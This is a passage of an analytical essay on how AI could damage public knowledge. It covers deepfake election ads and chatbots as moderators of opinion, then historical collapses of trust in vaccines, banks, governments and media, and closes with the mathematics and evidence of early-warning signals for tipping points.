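Spending on these ads rose more than 3,000-fold between the two election cycles. That increase would be a good test for a threshold, but no one has measured how many voters saw the ads and what harm they did. The best available judgement comes from a field report by Harvard's Ash Center, quoted in Kotran (2026), *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*. As of late October, the center knew of "no standout stories" of deepfakes significantly misleading any particular group of voters. This is evidence against a sudden collapse at this level of spending, but it doesn't rule out small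 effects on many people, which rarely become news stories. The report also came out before the last days of the campaign, when spending was still rising.

The harm to look for may also be hostility rather than deception. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Few viewers would think it was real, but it could still make them dislike him. Daniel Schiff, who helped measure the liar's dividend, said that deepfakes in 2024 had effectively stirred up partisan hostility. If so, AI advertising adds to affective polarization, and any harm would appear in surveys of how voters feel about their opponents. Campaigns have produced hostile ads for decades without AI, so researchers would have to separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary attack ads.

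Fakes can also get into outlets that people already trust. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped the operation. As fakes multiply, readers who turn to known sources rely on editors to catch such stories, and small newsrooms have the fewest editors.

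### Whether chatbots moderate opinion

Kotran, who describes his outlook as closer to pessimism than optimism, argues that chatbots may counteract the polarizing effects of social media, the reverse of what most writers on epistemic harm expect from AI. Social media companies earn money by holding attention, so their feeds favour whatever provokes people. A chatbot answers the question it is asked, and its makers' most valuable customers are lawyers, bankers and other professionals who need accurate answers. People who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling would then get better sources and see less from the extremes. He says a simulation that John Burn-Murdoch published in the *Financial Times* in March 2026 prompted the idea.

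If he is right, more exposure to AI would reduce epistemic harm, at least at first, so the dose-response curve would initially slope downwards. Some evidence supports him. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute where Ahmed works, tested popular chatbots on common election falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, and found that they consistently pushed back. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that the chatbots also avoid some of earlier models' obvious errors about elections.

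In the same tests, most of the chatbots could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a clip is genuine may get a confident wrong answer, so chatbots could add to confusion about recordings even if they help settle disputes about claims. CyberScoop also found that the chatbots gave voters less complete information than state and local sources did.

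Kotran's argument depends on what chatbots replace. He cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 42% of American adults said they use chatbots to search for information, more than for any other purpose. Many of them would otherwise have used a search engine and read an official page or a newspaper. For them the chatbot replaces reasonably good sources, so the gain could be small or negative. The gain is larger for people who give up an hour of scrolling, but the survey figure doesn't show how many do. Even for them, the X experiment suggests that opinions formed in the feed may persist after they stop using it.

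Whether a model gives a moderate answer also depends on the company that supplies it. Costello and colleagues found that some companies' models argue for conspiracy theories much more readily than others. Outsiders are also trying to influence the answers. Xinhua describes a new business of advising candidates on what AI models say about them, including one platform on the left that recommends ways to shape it. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," said Eric Wilson of the Center for Campaign Innovation, which does similar research on the right.

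In a survey of voters by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, only 1% named AI as their most credible source of election information, but about two in five had already received election details from an AI search summary. These summaries reach people who never chose to ask a chatbot and who would rarely see the false stories that circulate at the fringes of social media. Accurate summaries would inform these people, but mistaken ones would spread errors well beyond the 1% of people who used to see most false stories.

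Pulling everyone towards the centre does not necessarily make them better informed. When people rely on many newspapers and friends, some of their mistakes cancel out, but if most of them ask a few chatbots, they will share the same mistakes. In the model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, a single global system left beliefs worse on at least one topic. And when a company updates a chatbot with more than a billion weekly users, the answers change for all of them at once. Experiments on individuals cannot measure the effects of this kind of change, whether it makes public opinion more accurate or less.

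## How trust has collapsed in the past

History has examples of a whole society changing its mind at once, which randomized experiments can't reproduce. People have stopped trusting a vaccine, a bank or a government within days or months, while trust in American institutions has mostly declined over decades. Four questions help to compare these cases: how fast trust fell, what triggered the fall, whether a hidden weakness came first, and whether trust recovered. Nearly all of these falls came before generative AI, so any lesson about AI is an inference from their mechanisms.

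### The dengue vaccine in the Philippines

In 2015 the Philippines was among the ten countries with the most confidence in vaccines, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* (2025), a study of Philippine television coverage. In April 2016 the government began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine. In November 2017 its maker, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in people who had not had the disease before vaccination. The government suspended the programme, but more than 830,000 children had already received at least one dose.

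In a 2018 survey of 1,500 Filipinos, 21% strongly agreed that vaccines are safe, down from 82% in 2015. The surveys were three years apart, so they can't show how much of the fall came in the weeks after the announcement. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed*, a study of caregivers in one province, reports that parents also trusted the government less. Vaccination rates for other diseases dropped, and outbreaks of measles and polio followed.

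Some of this distrust was justified. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* cites an estimate that 80% to 85% of the vaccinated children had already had dengue. The vaccine raised the risk of severe illness for the rest, roughly 125,000 to 165,000 children, and their parents had good reason to be angry. But Sanofi's finding had no bearing on the measles vaccine, so the epistemic harm began when distrust spread to vaccines that were still safe.

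The 2015 survey showed no sign of trouble. The researchers who repeated it in 2018 blamed the collapse on political tension that was already building, and politicians quickly took up the scandal. If the researchers are right, people's trust in the officials who ran the programme was weak, which a survey about vaccines would not have measured.

Confidence has partly recovered. It was rising again by 2019 but was still below its 2015 level, according to *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*. The Vaccine Confidence Project's *The Philippines* reports that 83% of Filipinos felt that vaccines were safe in 2022, compared with 98% in 2015. These figures are higher than the 82% and 21% above because they also count people who agree less strongly. Dengvaxia may not explain the whole remaining gap, because the COVID-19 pandemic came in between, with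 a long lockdown and a strict vaccine mandate. Philippine policymakers described the recovery as "endless" in *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery*.

### HPV vaccination in Japan

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancer, which kills nearly 3,000 women a year in Japan, according to *Japan's Ongoing Crisis on HPV Vaccination*. The government began paying for a vaccine in 2010, and 70% to 80% of girls aged 12 to 16 received it. In March 2013 the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* published a story about a teenager who had trouble walking and doing arithmetic after her vaccination, and other newspapers' reporting turned sharply negative. The government added the vaccine to the national programme in April, then stopped actively recommending it in June. *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (2026) reports that the vaccination rate fell below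 1% within a year. Investigators later found no causal link between the vaccine and the reported symptoms.

Girls could still get the vaccine free of charge, so access was not the reason for the drop. Lost trust in vaccines explains only part of it. The newspaper stories and the government's decision to suspend its recommendation came within three months of each other, and even a parent who had read none of the stories would have noticed that the ministry no longer recommended the vaccine. The alarming stories also led to the suspension, which then made the stories look true.

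The ministry resumed its recommendation in April 2022, almost nine years later. By 2024 an estimated 39% of eligible girls had received one dose. This resembles hysteresis, because reassuring evidence about safety did not bring coverage back. But for most of that time the ministry's policy was holding coverage down, and nobody knows how quickly parents would have accepted the vaccine again if the ministry had resumed its recommendation in 2014.

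Some of the harm will outlast any recovery in trust. Most women born between 1994 and 1999 received the HPV vaccine as girls. *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void Left by Suspension* calculated that 90% of unvaccinated women past the target age would have needed the vaccine in the 2022 fiscal year to bring their lifetime risk of cervical cancer down to the same level.

### Runs on banks

In a bank run, people withdraw their money because they expect others to. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of bank runs in 1983. Banks take deposits that savers can withdraw at any time, and lend the money out for years. If too many savers want their money back at once, the bank has to sell its loans early for less than they would have earned.

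Suppose 100 savers each deposit $100, and the bank lends out all $10,000. Each $100 loan returns $200 after two years, but only $100 if the bank recalls it after one. The bank promises $120 to anyone who withdraws after one year, and divides whatever is left at the end of the second year among those who waited. In a normal year, 25 savers need their money early.

| Savers who withdraw after one year | What each of them gets | What each saver who waits gets |
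|---|---|---|
| 25 | $120 | $187 |
| 50 | $120 | $160 |
| 66 | $120 | $122 |
| 67 | $120 | $119 |
| 80 | $120 | $40 |
| 100 | $120 for the first 83, then almost nothing | – |

A saver who doesn't need the money early should wait if she expects 66 or fewer people to withdraw, and should withdraw right away if she expects more. This creates two steady states, one with 25 withdrawals and one with 100, and the bank's loans are equally good in both. A saver may run from a bank she knows is sound, just because she thinks others are about to run. A government can remove the bad steady state by guaranteeing that those who wait will get at least as much as those who don't. If savers believe the guarantee, nobody runs and the government never has to pay.

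Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, was less sound than the bank in the model. On March 8, 2023, it lost $1.8 billion selling $21 billion of bonds that had fallen in value, according to RAND's *Financial Panic in the Age of Digital Banking and Social Media* (2023). The next day, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion (Mollman, *Fortune*, 2023), and regulators closed the bank the following morning. In 2008, by contrast, the bank Washington Mutual failed more than eight months after reporting its first losses in decades.

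Smartphones and social media look like the obvious explanation for the difference. But the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) points out that large companies could already move money electronically by the late 1970s. The St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, compared seven severe runs, including these four:

| Bank | Deposits covered by insurance | Deposits withdrawn | Time taken |
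|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 74% | 10% | 16 days |
| Wachovia, 2008 | 61% | 4% | 19 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | 6% | 25%, with another 62% due the next day | 1 day |

Few deposits at Continental or SVB were insured, but Continental's big depositors came from many parts of the economy, while SVB's shared the same venture capital investors, who advised them to withdraw. The St. Louis Fed considers these connections among depositors the most unusual feature of the 2023 runs. Seven runs are too few to separate the effects of connections, insurance and technology, but the comparison shows that electronic withdrawal alone doesn't produce a one-day collapse.

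SVB was already weak before the run, so it was reasonable for depositors to leave. In a speech quoted by GARP, an association of risk managers, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's top bank supervisor, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" of financial risk. PBS reported that on the Sunday after the closure, regulators announced that SVB's customers could have all their money, insured or not. That removed their reason to panic, but it didn't protect other banks. Customers of First Republic, another bank, had withdrawn about 14% of its deposits on the Friday before the announcement, and they withdrew another 23% on the Monday after it.

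### Hidden opposition in Eastern Europe

In 1989, communist governments that had held power for four decades fell across Eastern Europe within months. Almost nobody had expected this, not even the people who brought them down. That April, the economist Timur Kuran had published an explanation for such surprises in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989). He argued that people who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. This "preference falsification" makes the government look far more secure than it is. If the opposition comes to look slightly larger, perhaps after an event that is unimportant in itself, some people may decide it is safe to speak, and each person who speaks makes it safer for the next.

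The chain reaction is the one in Granovetter's threshold model. Kuran offered an explanation for why nobody predicts it. Suppose that over ten years the share of citizens who privately want the government gone rises from 30% to 70%, while the share who say so stays at 1%. A pollster would find 99% support in both the first and last years, because people lie to pollsters as well as to neighbours. Yet the government has become much easier to topple, because many more people are waiting until it is safe to speak out. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people dislike hiding their views and are worse off for doing so, which helps to explain why they stop once they can.

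This account is hard to test because nearly everyone has a reason to claim, after a revolution, that they always opposed the old government. Surveys taken afterwards may therefore overstate how much hidden opposition there was. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann, reviewing a survey-based book on the East German revolution, praised its systematic analysis but disputed parts of its theory and data.

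By Kuran's account, people in Eastern Europe had lost trust in their communist governments before 1989, and that year they stopped pretending otherwise in public. They ended up knowing more about what their fellow citizens thought, so the end of the pretence repaired some of the harm to public knowledge.

### Sixty years of trust in American government

The evidence for slow collapses in trust comes from opinion polls. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) combines surveys by the Pew Research Center and five other polling operations that asked Americans whether they trust the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time". The share who said they did was 73% in 1958, 77% in 1964 and 17% in September 2025, and most of the fall happened in ten years.

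| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 77% | 80% | 73% |
| 1966 | 65% | 71% | 54% |
| 1968 | 62% | 66% | 60% |
| 1970 | 54% | 52% | 61% |
| 1972 | 53% | 48% | 62% |
| 1974 | 36% | 36% | 38% |

The clearest step is the 17-point drop in trust between 1972 and 1974. In those years reporters and investigators exposed the Watergate scandal, in which President Nixon's associates burgled the Democratic Party's offices and he helped to cover it up. Trust fell in both parties, by 24 points among Republicans, Nixon's own party, and by 12 among Democrats. The economy was also getting worse, so Watergate may not explain the whole drop. Because the surveys were two years apart, they can't show whether trust fell within weeks or over the whole period.

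The fall during the Vietnam War was less even. Trust dropped 12 points between 1964 and 1966, as the war escalated, and barely moved over the next two years. It fell another 8 points between 1968 and 1970, when it dropped 14 points among Democrats but held steady among Republicans. Nixon, a Republican, had taken office in January 1969, so that part of the decline looks more like a partisan reaction than a drop caused by the war.

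No sudden change in trust after 1974 lasted. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government fell gradually to about a quarter in 1980, recovered to between 40% and 50% in the mid-1980s, fell to about 20% in 1994 and rose again as the economy improved. Polls by CBS and the *New York Times* found 31% in January 2001, 55% that October, after the September 11 attacks, and 38% the following July. A shock can therefore raise trust suddenly too, though most of this gain disappeared within nine months. Since 2007, trust has stayed at about 30% or below.

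These polling series are too noisy to show small, sudden changes in trust. In mid-October 2008, a poll by CBS and the *Times* put trust at 17%, while one by the National Election Study put it at 31%.

More recently, Democrats' and Republicans' trust has moved sharply in opposite directions, leaving the total nearly flat. Overall trust fell from 22% in May 2024 to 17% in September 2025, after the presidency had changed hands, while Democrats' trust fell from 35% to 9% and Republicans' rose from 11% to 26%. A similar split has appeared in trust in official information, which matters more directly for public knowledge. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC, found that the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies fell from 72% in 2024 to 41% in 2026, a bigger two-year drop than Watergate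 caused. The share of Republicans rose from 26% to 49%.

Swings like these have reversed when the White House changed parties, so they show no sign of hysteresis. They are still harmful, because a citizen whose belief in an inflation figure depends on who is president isn't judging the figure on its merits.

Other measures have declined in both parties. Gallup found record lows in trust in all three branches of the federal government (Jones, 2026, *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths*). Gallup also asks whether people trust Americans as a whole to make democratic judgements. In 1976, two years after Nixon resigned, 86% did, so losing faith in politicians had not made people lose faith in one another. The share was still 78% in 2005, but it has been below 60% since 2018 and reached 51% in 2026, with Democrats and Republicans almost equal (Scribner, 2026, *Americans are losing faith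 in their fellow voters*). Since 2023 it has fallen gradually, by one or two points a year. This matters because people who think their neighbours can't judge evidence have less reason to try to persuade them.

### Trust in the news media

When Gallup first asked in the 1970s, 68% to 72% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in the press and broadcasters to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The figure was 53% in 1997, 44% in 2004 and 28% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* It rose to 33% in 2026, and *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes the gain mainly to Republicans.

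More than a third of the long decline in Americans' trust in the media happened between the 1970s and 1997, when Gallup didn't ask about it. Trust might have fallen by half a point every year or by 15 points in a single year. The average also hides a sudden change among Republicans. Gallup reported that the share of them with no trust at all in the media rose by 21 points to 48% between 2015 and 2017, as Donald Trump won the presidency while attacking the press. The share of Democrats with at least a fair amount of trust rose from 51% in 2016 to 76% in 2018. It has since fallen back to 50%, while the Republican share jumped from 8% to 22% in the past year, according to *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026).

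Some of the remaining decline comes from younger generations replacing older ones. In the early 2000s, just over half of every age group trusted the media. From 2023 to 2025, 43% of people over 65 did, compared with no more than 28% of any younger group. If people keep their current views, average trust will keep falling as older people die.

Survey wording matters a great deal. In September 2026, the same month in which Gallup found 33%, the Pew Research Center found that 62% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in information from national news organizations. Pew's earlier figures were 76% in early 2016, 67% in March 2025 and 56% that September (Eddy 2026, *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen in the Past Year*). Trust therefore fell 11 points in six months, then regained 6 of them within a year. The two 2025 figures alone could easily have been mistaken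 for a collapse.

Neither series changed abruptly after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Gallup's figure was 34% in 2022, then 32%, 31%, 28% and 33%. AP-NORC found that daily use of AI chatbots nearly doubled between 2024 and 2026, from 6% to 11% of adults, while the share who find it easy to know whether information is true changed little and is now 37%. These are weak tests of AI's effect on trust, because many other things affect trust and a measure that is already low has less room to fall.

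### What the fast collapses share, and what AI could supply

Accounts of sudden collapses tend to include an event that everyone hears about at once, a reason for people to act when others do, and private doubts that surveys missed. Only the collapse in Eastern Europe clearly had all three.

Every fast case had a focal event, and Eastern Europe had several, including the opening of the Berlin Wall. Three of the four cases started with an announcement or report from a credible source: a vaccine's manufacturer, a leading newspaper and then a ministry, and a bank reporting its own loss. AI makes such sources easy to imitate. The real institution can deny a fake within hours, which would probably be soon enough for a vaccine programme but might be too late for a bank, since SVB lost a quarter of its deposits in a day. AI could also cause a genuine focal event, for example if a court found that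 it had jailed people on the basis of fabricated recordings.

Tipping points arise when people have a reason to act because others are acting, and the vaccine cases mostly lack such a reason. A saver gains by withdrawing money when others do, and a protester is safer in a larger crowd. A parent gains nothing by refusing the measles vaccine when other parents refuse it, and their refusal makes her child more likely to catch measles. She may still copy them, but the simplest explanation of the vaccine collapses is that one piece of news reached everybody in the same month, which can cause a sudden drop without a tipping point.

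The same reasoning may explain why trust in the news has mostly declined gradually. A reader has no reason to drop an accurate newspaper just because other readers have, unless it loses so much income that its reporting gets worse. The closest thing to a bank run in public knowledge happens when honest witnesses and reporters leave a market full of fakes, because each departure makes audiences more suspicious of those who stay.

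AI can make it look as though others are acting when they aren't. AI-generated posts from fake customers about withdrawing their savings could convince a saver that enough people are running to make it sensible to join them, even if nobody has withdrawn any money. AI could also make people more alike, as SVB's depositors were. If millions of savers ask the same few chatbots whether a bank is safe, they may get the same answer within the same hour. Nobody has yet measured how strongly chatbots synchronize people's decisions, though this seems easier to study than most risks in this field.

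AI may both create private doubts and hide them. People who watched AI-generated videos in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues became more doubtful about genuine ones, and a survey about trust in newspapers might not detect that. Artificial accounts that praise a government or an institution could hide real discontent, which would make an eventual collapse more surprising. But there is little evidence of hidden doubt outside Eastern Europe. SVB's weakness was visible in its accounts, and its supervisors could have acted on it. Filipino parents may have had no doubts until Sanofi gave them a reason.

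### The collapses that did not happen

Historians choose these cases because trust collapsed, which makes the conditions that preceded the collapse look more dangerous than they are. Suppose that 1,000 institutions suffer a public scandal and five of them collapse. A researcher who studies only those five will find a scandal every time, even though only one scandal in 200 leads to a collapse. To estimate the danger, she also needs to study the other 995, but few people write about them.

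Records of near misses are sometimes secret. In 2008, supervisors feared that Citibank, one of the largest American banks, would lose 2% of its deposits a day, and calculated that losing 7.2% would use up its available cash. Citibank survived, but the St. Louis Fed had to leave the episode out of its table of runs because nobody has published the details.

To estimate how often trust collapses, researchers need studies that also cover cases where it did not. *Mapping global trends* estimated vaccine confidence in 149 countries between 2015 and 2019. It singles out the Philippines and Indonesia for sharp falls in confidence, and reports signs of rising confidence in much of Europe, including France, where it had long been low. This suggests that national collapses are rare, though a four-year window would miss many. Researchers could learn more by comparing countries that faced the same scare,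 as *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares* does for seven.

Polls are also a poor guide to what people do. Readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* who took a quiz on AI fakes trusted the newspaper slightly less afterwards but visited its website more. People in Eastern Europe professed loyalty to their governments until they marched against them. A saver can withdraw her money from a bank she trusts because she doesn't trust other savers to leave theirs in. Vaccination records, deposits and subscriptions measure behaviour directly, but behaviour can change for reasons other than trust, for example when a ministry stops recommending a vaccine.

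Finally, lower trust can be a sign that public knowledge is working. Americans in 1974 had just learned that their president had lied to them, and the 77% who trusted the government in 1964 may have trusted it too much. Epistemic harm depends on whether trust matches trustworthiness. By that standard, the worst cases here are those in which Japanese girls went without a safe vaccine and Filipino children caught measles. A trust survey can't distinguish these cases from the justified loss of trust in Nixon, since it records a fall in both.

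| Case | How fast trust or its signs fell | Trigger | Hidden weakness first? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines in the Philippines | Strong belief in safety fell from 82% to 21% between 2015 and 2018 | Sanofi's warning about Dengvaxia, November 2017 | Political tension, but no sign in the vaccine survey | Partial: 83% called vaccines safe in 2022, compared with 98% in 2015 |
| HPV vaccination in Japan | Coverage fell from over 70% to under 1% within a year | Newspaper stories, then the ministry's suspension, 2013 | No clear evidence | Partial: 39% had one dose by 2024, after the recommendation resumed |
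| Silicon Valley Bank | A quarter of deposits left in one day, March 2023 | The bank's $1.8 billion loss | Yes: mismanaged risk and very few insured deposits | The bank failed, but depositors got their money |
| Eastern Europe | Public support for governments crumbled within months, 1989 | Small protests that grew | Yes, by Kuran's account: people hid their opposition | The old governments never returned |
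| Trust in US government | From 77% in 1964 to 36% in 1974, then ups and downs to 17% in 2025 | Vietnam and Watergate, later changes of president | No sign in the early polls | Temporary, in the mid-1980s and after September 11, 2001 |
| Trust in US news media | From about 70% in the 1970s to 28% in 2025 | No single event; a partisan step around 2016 | Unknown, because polls are missing from the 1970s to 1997 | Slight: 33% in 2026 |

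## Whether early-warning signals can work

Filipinos' confidence in vaccines looked strong two years before it collapsed, and Eastern Europeans hid their doubts from pollsters until 1989. Ecologists and climate scientists have proposed measuring how fast a system recovers from small disturbances instead of how healthy it looks. Recovery slows as a system nears a fold, a type of tipping point, and this "critical slowing down" could give an early warning before the harm becomes large. The mathematics is sound, and experimenters have seen the signal in laboratories, but it is much harder to find in data about people, and some kinds of collapse don't produce it.

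### Why recovery slows near a fold

The simplest equation with a fold is dx/dt = m − x². Here x is the state of the system, perhaps how well a public settles questions of fact, measured relative to its value at the fold. The safety margin, m, shrinks as pressure on the system grows.

The condition x stops changing when x² = m, so there are steady states at √m and −√m. If x rises a little above √m, x² exceeds m and x falls back. If x drops a little below √m, it climbs back. Any small push away from −√m grows, so if a shock takes x below −√m, it keeps falling. As m shrinks to zero, the two states meet and the good one disappears.

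Suppose a small shock moves x from √m to √m + u. Then du/dt = m − (√m + u)² = −2√m·u − u². When u is small, u² is negligible, so the shock fades at the rate 2√m, which approaches zero as m does.

Real systems receive small shocks all the time. If recovery is slow, the effect of each shock remains when the next arrives, so the effects accumulate. In a short time dt, random shocks of strength s add s²dt to the variance, V (the average squared distance from the steady state), and recovery removes 4√m·V·dt. The two balance when V = s²/(4√m). Slow recovery also makes each reading more like the one before it. The correlation between readings one time unit apart is e^(−2√m).

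| Safety margin (m) | Time for a shock to fade by half | Variance, relative to m = 1 | Correlation one time unit apart | Sudden drop that would tip the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.14 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 0.04 | 1.73 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 3.47 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

As m falls from 1 to 0.04, the variance rises fivefold and the correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.67. The condition itself falls from 1 to 0.2, but an observer doesn't know where zero is. On a trust scale with the fold at 60, this would be a drop from 61 to 60.2.

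### How much data the signal needs

Suppose the time unit is a year and a government has 40 annual surveys. It computes the correlation between successive years in the first 20 and again in the last 20, and the margin has shrunk from 1 to 0.04 in between. The standard error of a correlation r from n readings is about √((1 − r²)/n), which is 0.22 for the first window and 0.17 for the second. The two correlations differ by 0.54, which is only about two standard errors of the difference, so 40 years of surveys would barely distinguish a safe society from one near collapse. Short records also tend to understate high correlations, which narrows the gap, and real polls add polling errors.

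Daily data from online platforms look far better. With a time unit of one day, two one-year windows separate the same correlations by more than eight standard errors. But this works only for behaviour that recovers within days, such as what people post. If trust takes months or years to recover, daily readings over the same two 20-year windows would raise the separation only from about two standard errors to a little over three, because the record would contain the same number of shocks and recoveries.

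Taking readings too rarely can erase the signal. At m = 0.04, readings seven time units apart have a correlation of only 0.06, so weekly averages of something that recovers in days show almost no correlation from one week to the next. Missing readings and outliers also cause problems, which *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025) examines with artificial data. Disturbances that are correlated over time can also raise or lower both indicators when the system's resilience hasn't changed.

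### From climate records to social media

Experiments with lasers and nerve cells had already confirmed critical slowing down by 2009, when *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues) reviewed evidence from less controlled systems. Correlation between successive readings had risen before each of eight abrupt climate shifts, including the one that covered Antarctica with ice about 34 million years ago. Variance in the brain's electrical activity can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure. Other teams have since deliberately pushed laboratory populations, and in one case a whole lake, towards collapse and found these signals.

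In *Anticipating Critical Transitions* (2012), Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues linked these signals to research on which networks are prone to collapse. That research suggests that some warnings don't require a long record. For example, someone who knew in 2022 that Silicon Valley Bank's depositors shared the same advisers could have called the bank fragile without even a year of withdrawal data.

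The best-known test on public opinion concerns measles. Pananos, Bury and colleagues (2017), in *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior*, studied tweets and Google searches before and after the outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in late 2014. In their model, the share of people who favour vaccination, x, changes at the rate

κx(1 − x)(−ω + I + δ(2x − 1)).

Here ω is how risky the vaccine seems relative to the disease, I is the share of people infected, δ is the strength of social norms, and κ is how fast people learn from one another. With no infections and nearly everyone in favour, a small group of doubters shrinks at the rate κ(δ − ω). If ω rises from half of δ to nine-tenths of it, doubters return to the majority view five times more slowly. The share in favour needed for support to recover also rises, from 75% to 95%, and support collapses when ω reaches δ.

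In tweets by Californians who favoured the vaccine, variance and correlation rose for several years before the outbreak and fell afterwards. Pananos and colleagues interpret this as a public that approached a tipping point and retreated when measles frightened people. But among tweets against the vaccine, variance rose in all three data sets while correlation rose in only one. When the team grouped the tweets by week instead of by day, the rise in correlation disappeared, as the arithmetic above would suggest, since a typical news item on Twitter lasts less than a day. Even in simulations that contained a tipping point, only about two-thirds of runs showed the expected rise and fall. Because vaccination didn't collapse, nobody can check how close California came to a tipping point.

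Later work replaced the two standard indicators with machine learning. He and Bauch (2025), in *Forecasting infectious disease outbreak risks from vaccine sentiments on social media*, trained neural networks on simulated outbreaks. On simulated data, the networks were better than variance and correlation at detecting transitions and avoiding false alarms. Bauch told The Debrief (*Researchers Have Developed a New Tool to Help Predict Emerging Disease Hotspots*) that the method gave much more warning of the California outbreak than counting sceptical posts did, and that the team had compared California with similar regions that had no outbreak. That is the right comparison, but a single outbreak can't show how often the method would be wrong.

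Reddit's r/place, a game in which millions of users drew pictures together on a shared canvas, supplied thousands of transitions to study. Groups defended their pictures and sometimes took over other people's. Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025), in *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, trained an algorithm on the 2022 game to predict when a picture was about to change suddenly. It caught half of the changes due within 20 minutes and raised a false alarm on 3.6% of readings when no change was due that soon. It far outperformed variance, the best of the standard indicators. It did almost as well on the 2023 game, which was not used in training.

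The algorithm predicted only half of the changes. Its 20-minute warnings were no better than guesses for 27% of the changes, and its one-hour warnings for 41%. It also needed thousands of past examples to learn from, which exist for pictures in a game but not for collapses of trust in a country's courts.

Two papers from 2026 cover signals that don't require a long record. In simulations, *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (2026) finds that opinion breaks into more fragments well before a new view takes over, while that view still has few supporters. An observer would need to know only what people think, not who influences whom. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) covers networks whose members differ from one another. A government could compare many towns in the same month instead of following one country for decades. But towns differ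 for reasons unrelated to a tipping point, so a wide spread of opinion among them is not a warning by itself.

### Missed alarms

Some collapses give no warning because the system was never drifting towards a fold. In the table above, a society with a margin of 0.25 recovers from any sudden drop smaller than 1. It collapses after a drop of 1.1, although its variance and correlation had been steady for years. Sanofi's announcement about its dengue vaccine was such a shock, and a convincing fake at the wrong moment could be another.

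Chance can also cause a large change without warning, even without a single large shock. Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, found that countries move between more and less democratic systems in steps that vary widely in size and in the time between them. A random-walk model closely reproduces the past three decades of these moves. In such a model, a large step is an unusual random draw, so nothing leads up to it.

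Pressure can also change too quickly for early-warning signals to work. The derivation assumes that the margin shrinks slowly compared with the time the system needs to recover. AI text spread across the web in under four years. If a form of trust takes a year to recover, that period would allow perhaps four readings.

More frequent attacks can even reverse the usual warning signal, which is slower recovery from small disturbances. Falmagne and colleagues built a simple model of a picture under attack. When the defenders weakened, the picture returned to normal more slowly after a small disturbance. When the attacks grew more frequent instead, it returned faster as the sudden change approached. Tired fact-checkers resemble the weakened defenders, and a growing flood of fakes resembles the more frequent attacks. Someone who monitors only for slower recovery could mistake the effect of the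 flood for a sign of good health.

### False alarms

Recovery also slows before changes that are steep but reversible, as Scheffer and colleagues noted in 2009. For example, suppose that in the invented society where people give up checking what they read, the share who have given up moves gradually towards the level given by the S-curve. A small disturbance then fades at the rate 1 − bF′, where F′ is how many more people per 100 give up when false items rise by one percentage point, and b is how many percentage points each of those people adds to the false items that everyone sees.

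| | Feedback strong enough for a fold (b = 0.4) | Feedback too weak for a fold (b = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| False items from outside | 15% | 22.5% |
| Recovery speed, compared with no feedback | 29% | 25% |
| What happens if outside supply keeps rising | Nearly everyone gives up, and cutting the supply back to 10% hardly helps | Many more people give up, but they return if the supply falls |

The society without a fold recovers more slowly than the one with a fold. In either society, an alarm would correctly indicate that a rapid change was near, but only the government of the society with a fold would have to act before the change to avoid lasting damage. The governments would need to measure b to know which situation they were in.

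Another error comes from studying only systems that collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) names this error after a mistake in a 1968 California trial. An expert testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a witness's description, and the lower courts treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match.

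Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point, but some died out by chance. Variance and correlation rose more often in the 266 that did, before they collapsed, than in the populations that survived. A population can cross the threshold by chance only through a run of losses, and such a run looks like slow recovery. Finding warnings before most historical collapses is therefore weaker evidence for early-warning signals than it seems. Replicated experiments avoid this bias because they include every population, whether it collapsed or not.

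The same caution applies to *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), which found critical slowing down in 88.2% of students who dropped out, before they left. The usefulness of that figure depends on how often the signal also appeared in students who stayed.

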